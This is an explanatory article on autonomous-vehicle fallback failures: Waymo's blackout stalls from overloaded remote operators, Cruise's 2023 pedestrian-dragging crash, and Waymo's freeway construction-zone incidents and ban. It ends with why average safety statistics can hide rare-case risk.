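On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The correct response to a dark signal is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had programmed its cars to do this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

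Sometimes, however, the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

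Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, but does not give the number at dark signals. The share of crossings that involved a long wait could therefore be between almost none and roughly 23% (1,593 out of 7,000). The 7,000 successes alone are weak evidence of how well the fallback worked.

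The city's records describe the effects on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Some of the trouble began before 5 pm. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

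### When every car asks at once

Philip Koopman, one of the researchers behind the Ballista tests of operating systems, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each request for help was reasonable, but there were too many for the people answering them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 driverless cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer. If every car asks for help about once an hour, at unrelated times, about 13 requests arrive per minute. The workers can handle 20 per minute, so most cars get an answer quickly.

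If the lights go out and every car needs help after 15 minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to reach all 800 cars. Each car then stands still for 25 minutes after every 15 minutes of driving, and about 500 are stationary at any moment, even though cars need help only four times as often while driving. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to five minutes, and about 54 workers would almost eliminate it.

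The company had staff for rare, separate events, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars at once. Because the cars ran the same software, many of them needed help with the same decision. A taxi company with 800 human drivers would not have had this problem, since a driver doesn't need to phone the office about a dark signal. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. The power cut also overloaded the hotline for emergency services, which was another fallback.

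Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The marking gives every car there more context, so fewer need to send requests. One human decision can replace hundreds of separate ones, which helps more than hiring a few extra operators, but a wrong decision would also affect hundreds of cars.

These changes are specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo car instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that human drivers also queued behind the robotaxis, until they realised that the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of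 a company's fleet. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the cars' connection to remote staff at the same time.

### A pull-over with a person underneath

Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting for a human. A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did far more harm by not waiting. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the robotaxi's lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her:

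| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
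| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software moved the car to reach a minimal risk condition. The safest action was to stay still because the pedestrian was under the car, though clearing the lane may well be sensible after a minor side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also had the car's position wrong, as the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

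The investigators found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. The program carried out a planned response to a situation it had misidentified, which makes this a silent failure. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify them as part of a person.

Two simpler responses worked better than pulling over. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, but it still ordered an emergency stop because something was in the road ahead. Later it slowed the car because a wheel was slipping, without identifying the cause. If it had not slowed, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Neither response depended on identifying the obstacle, whereas pulling over was safe only if the software had located everybody.

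Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person is clear. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have chosen its design because people had harshly criticised the company when its stranded cars blocked traffic.

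Getting a car to clear the road sooner conflicts with making it slower to move after a crash if one rule has to cover every case, but separate rules can meet both aims. Waiting for staff makes sense after a collision because moving the car could kill somebody, and collisions are rare and usually happen one at a time, so staff can deal with each one quickly. Waiting at unlit traffic lights causes more disruption and protects people less, because there are many of them to deal with and a known procedure for crossing them.

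Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after collisions. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because of a dispute over whether the company had told regulators about the dragging. Cruise later closed its robotaxi business.

### Closed freeway lanes

A car's fallback can also fail to start. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in 13 reported incidents, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. On 18 May alone, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software.

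Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes two causes from the recall filing: "failing to recognize the construction zone" and giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These need different repairs, because in the first case the software misses the closure, while in the second it may detect the closure and still steer into it to avoid something else.

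The cars began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of them entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve ordinary streets. It said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

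A car should stay out of a closed lane. The cars could have slowed down, asked for help or pulled over, but only if their software had registered that something was wrong. Detectors for unfamiliar input could in principle do this, though no detector works everywhere. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for the ones in May. Those corrections may have covered the earlier layouts of cones and signs without teaching the cars to recognise closures in general, but the published accounts don't establish this.

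### What a good average leaves out

Waymo also has a strong safety record. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's figures of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. These figures are compatible with the DMV's order because they average over all miles, most of which are ordinary driving.

Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in a construction zone. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has eight in ordinary traffic and ten in construction zones. Its total of 18 is 82% lower, even though it is ten times as dangerous in construction zones. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are that dangerous in construction zones, but the 82% figure does not rule it out.

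The average also leaves out some kinds of harm and some kinds of road. The count of injury crashes does not include cases where a car drives between cones without hitting anyone or delays an ambulance. In one filing with the state, Waymo said its published comparison with human drivers covered surface streets, so that version provided no evidence about freeways.

The average is still the right figure for some purposes, such as comparing these cars with human drivers on city streets. If it is accurate, riders there are safer than with a typical human driver, and banning the cars would probably lead to more injuries. The average predicts less well when the company adds a new kind of road, or when something happens that isn't in the record, such as a major earthquake.

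Estimating the risk at closures requires counting the closures the cars met as well as the ones they entered. Thirteen incidents could be 13 out of 50 or 13 out of 50,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 varied closures without an error would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. Another million miles of open road would add almost nothing to that estimate. The DMV has asked for this kind of evidence. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before the department will consider letting them back.
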